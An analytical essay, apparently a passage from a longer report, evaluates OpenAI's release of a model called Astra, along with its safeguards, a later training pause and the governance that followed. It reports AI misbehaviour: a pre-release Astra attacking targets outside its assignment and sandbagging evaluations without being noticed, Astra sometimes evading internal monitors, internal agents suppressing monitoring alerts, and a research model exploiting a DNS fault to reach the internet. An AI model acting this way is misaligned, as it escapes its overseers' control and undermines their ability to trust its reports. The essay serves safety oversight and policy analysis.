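Strong evidence supports the finding that Astra is Critical. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. On that test, Astra did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate assessment led by experts, Astra built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file.

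The evidence about safeguards consists mainly of comparisons with GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | Conditions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing disallowed cyber requests | OpenAI's own collection of "jailbreaks", which are attempts to get round a model's refusals | Refused 59% | Refused 91.5% |
| Staying on task instead of attacking nearby security systems | Simulated environment with very hard hacking tasks; OpenAI's safeguards did not intervene | Tried to attack in 56% of tests | Never tried |
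| Accepting a rejection by an automatic reviewer | Simulated office work, starting just after the rejection | Less consistent than Astra | Never tried to get round the reviewer |
| Avoiding serious misbehaviour | Simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks | About twice as many flags as Astra | About half as many flags as Sol |

The refusal figures mean that the share of disallowed requests Astra accepted fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of about 4.8. If Astra without safeguards were ten times as dangerous as GPT-5.6 Sol, and the risk from each accepted request rose in proportion, the total risk from accepted requests would be about twice as high as before. The risk would fall only if Astra were less than about 4.8 times as dangerous. Nobody has published an estimate of how dangerous Astra is relative to Sol without safeguards.

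Repeated attempts also raise the chance of success. If each of ten attempts had an independent 8.5% chance, at least one would succeed 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10). Real attempts are not independent, and a model that accepts a request may still give a useless answer. Beyond refusals, OpenAI uses separate filters, watches accounts for suspicious patterns and applies stricter limits to users it considers high-risk. The remaining risk could therefore be far lower than the refusal rate suggests. But neither the announcement of 1 September nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release two days later, contains a figure for that risk or a pass mark for any safeguard. The framework requires OpenAI to choose a pass mark for each safeguard.

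The tests of staying within authorised scope had better results, but those results are harder to generalise. A model that does not misbehave in 300 tests could still have a true misbehaviour rate of about 1%. The result also depends heavily on the scenario. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reached a contrary finding on a pre-release version of Astra. That version attacked targets outside its assignment several times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol did, according to *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, 2026). The institute ran its tests in simulation with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

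Both results can be true, because the scenarios differed and neither test used the product that customers use. But OpenAI calls alignment (how reliably a model acts as its developer intends) its primary defence against a model that misbehaves on its own. The institute's finding is evidence that this defence may not hold outside the situations OpenAI tested.

One of the backup defences, monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, also became weaker. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to underperform in an evaluation without being noticed, it succeeded, and when asked to carry out sabotage, it could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI stresses that testers had instructed the model to do these things, and that it found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking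 text. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these results on the day of the release.

OpenAI therefore justified a release under an adequacy rule mainly with evidence that Astra was safer than its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. This evidence shows that the risk is acceptable only if GPT-5.6 Sol's level of protection would have been acceptable for a model with Astra's abilities. It also doesn't establish best practice, because OpenAI compared Astra with its earlier model and not with the best methods known in the industry.

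The better argument for adequacy is that OpenAI limited access. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra's advanced hacking abilities, and a programme for defenders was to follow. Limiting access directly reduces the danger from misuse, much as the invented developer under the EU Code got below its ceiling by selling only to vetted laboratories. It does less to reduce the danger from a model that misbehaves on its own.

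### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, a research model in training used a faulty setting in DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses, to gain limited internet access. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* that OpenAI then halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days.

This happened 23 days after OpenAI restarted its largest run under the new security requirements. In August the company had described network controls designed to prevent a single compromised component from giving a model access to the internet. The incident is direct evidence that OpenAI judged its development safeguards sufficient too soon, at least for the system involved. OpenAI stopped a longer list of things afterwards, which suggests that it took the failure seriously.

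In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI concluded that the responsible approach was to train frontier models without live internet access. It also introduced a control system that, according to IT之家, can stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction.

*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI abandoned a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. In November OpenAI cited the model as an example of holding back a model when it needs more time to meet its safety standards.

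OpenAI's decision to hold back Astra's successor is the best evidence that its rule can stop a release the company wants to make. A company that only did its best, whatever the remaining risk, would have had no reason to hold the model back. But because OpenAI has not published a pass mark, outsiders cannot tell whether the original Astra passed a test that its successor failed, or whether the company raised its standard after the September incident. Either explanation would be reasonable, but the second would mean that Astra remained on sale after OpenAI had decided that its old standard was too low.

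### Safety cases for training

On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledges that safety arguments for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

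The fullest account of the procedure is by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn:

- The case covers how OpenAI trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors the model.
- Another member of the team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the case and gives an independent view of the risk, and the training team has to respond.
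- Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- The run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
- If a new problem could invalidate the case, OpenAI must act on a plan to pause every affected run.

The vetoes are a substantial change from the Preparedness Framework, under which the advisory group can only make recommendations. Under the guidelines, one unconvinced executive could stop a run. The guidelines also put the burden of proof on the team that wants to proceed, as nuclear licensing does. OpenAI was already introducing the guidelines when it published them.

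The dissent report could be useful even without a numerical ceiling, because its author's job is to find reasons to stop. Its value depends on whether the author can criticise colleagues freely. To address the training team's incentives, the guidelines base the responsible leaders' performance reviews partly on the safety case and the response to incidents.

However, The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines do not cover internal or external deployment, so they would not have applied to the decision to release Astra. The guidelines also start at reinforcement learning, after a model has learned most of its general knowledge from data. Feakins and colleagues had argued that a safety case should start before training, with decisions about that data. By November, OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from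 research to employee use, and another before public release.

### Who judged

Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision, including whether to accept any remaining risk. Company leaders appoint the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group and can act without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. OpenAI therefore judged the safeguards on a model it wanted to sell, subject to its own board.

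Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, says the committee can supposedly halt a release, and calls the July attack the most significant test of that arrangement so far. OpenAI mentioned no decision by the committee in its announcements of 1 and 3 September. The committee may have reviewed the release without saying so, but an undisclosed review gives the public little reassurance.

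In September Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists them as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will assess whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI would notice.

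Researchers told Boise State Public Radio that this fell far short of the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

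Under the terms thezvi quotes from Apollo in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how a removal affects its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but thinks OpenAI has retreated from what Altman promised.

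These assessments could reveal a bad judgment, which is an improvement on leaving the company to assess itself, but they do not give anyone outside the company the power to make the decision. They also concentrate on models in training and internal use, so they will not settle whether OpenAI's protections against criminal use of the released Astra are good enough.

### California's lawsuit and OpenAI's proposal

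California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on the day it signed those agreements. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the testing that led to the July attack, not the release of Astra. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without the safeguards "necessary to adequately protect the public". The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta calling the attack "entirely foreseeable".

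The state relies on its laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. Its frontier AI statute, SB 53, sets no limit on risk, so an attorney general who wants a court to consider whether safeguards were adequate has to use older, more general law. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His allegations remain unproven, but if he succeeds, a court may have to define adequate safeguards for AI development before any legislature has.

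An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the lawsuit singles the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. This is an appeal to the state of the industry, which American courts have long treated as relevant but not decisive. He also pointed to the technical reports and stronger safeguards that OpenAI has produced since July. But Bonta cites OpenAI's own reports that its internal agents had suppressed monitoring alerts and that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable. Companies may publish less if they expect their disclosures to be used against them in lawsuits.

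OpenAI defends itself more broadly in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November. It says its September pause hurt it competitively, and complains that it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. It proposes that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. It also wants to limit how far AI systems may surpass human abilities, though the limits could rise as safety methods improve. The idea builds on an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

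OpenAI would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, with lower figures meaning better prediction. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. This would be simpler than running hundreds of tests, but Pachocki acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published perplexity figures, because they come from its internal code. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds and what part governments would play.

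The proposal would apply an adequacy rule to every developer but, like OpenAI's own framework, sets no numerical standard for "sufficient". Its criterion for passing the first threshold is how well people can monitor a model. Astra did worse on this than the model it replaced, so developers would have to decide whether a decline of that size is acceptable, and OpenAI would have to apply that decision to a model it already sells.
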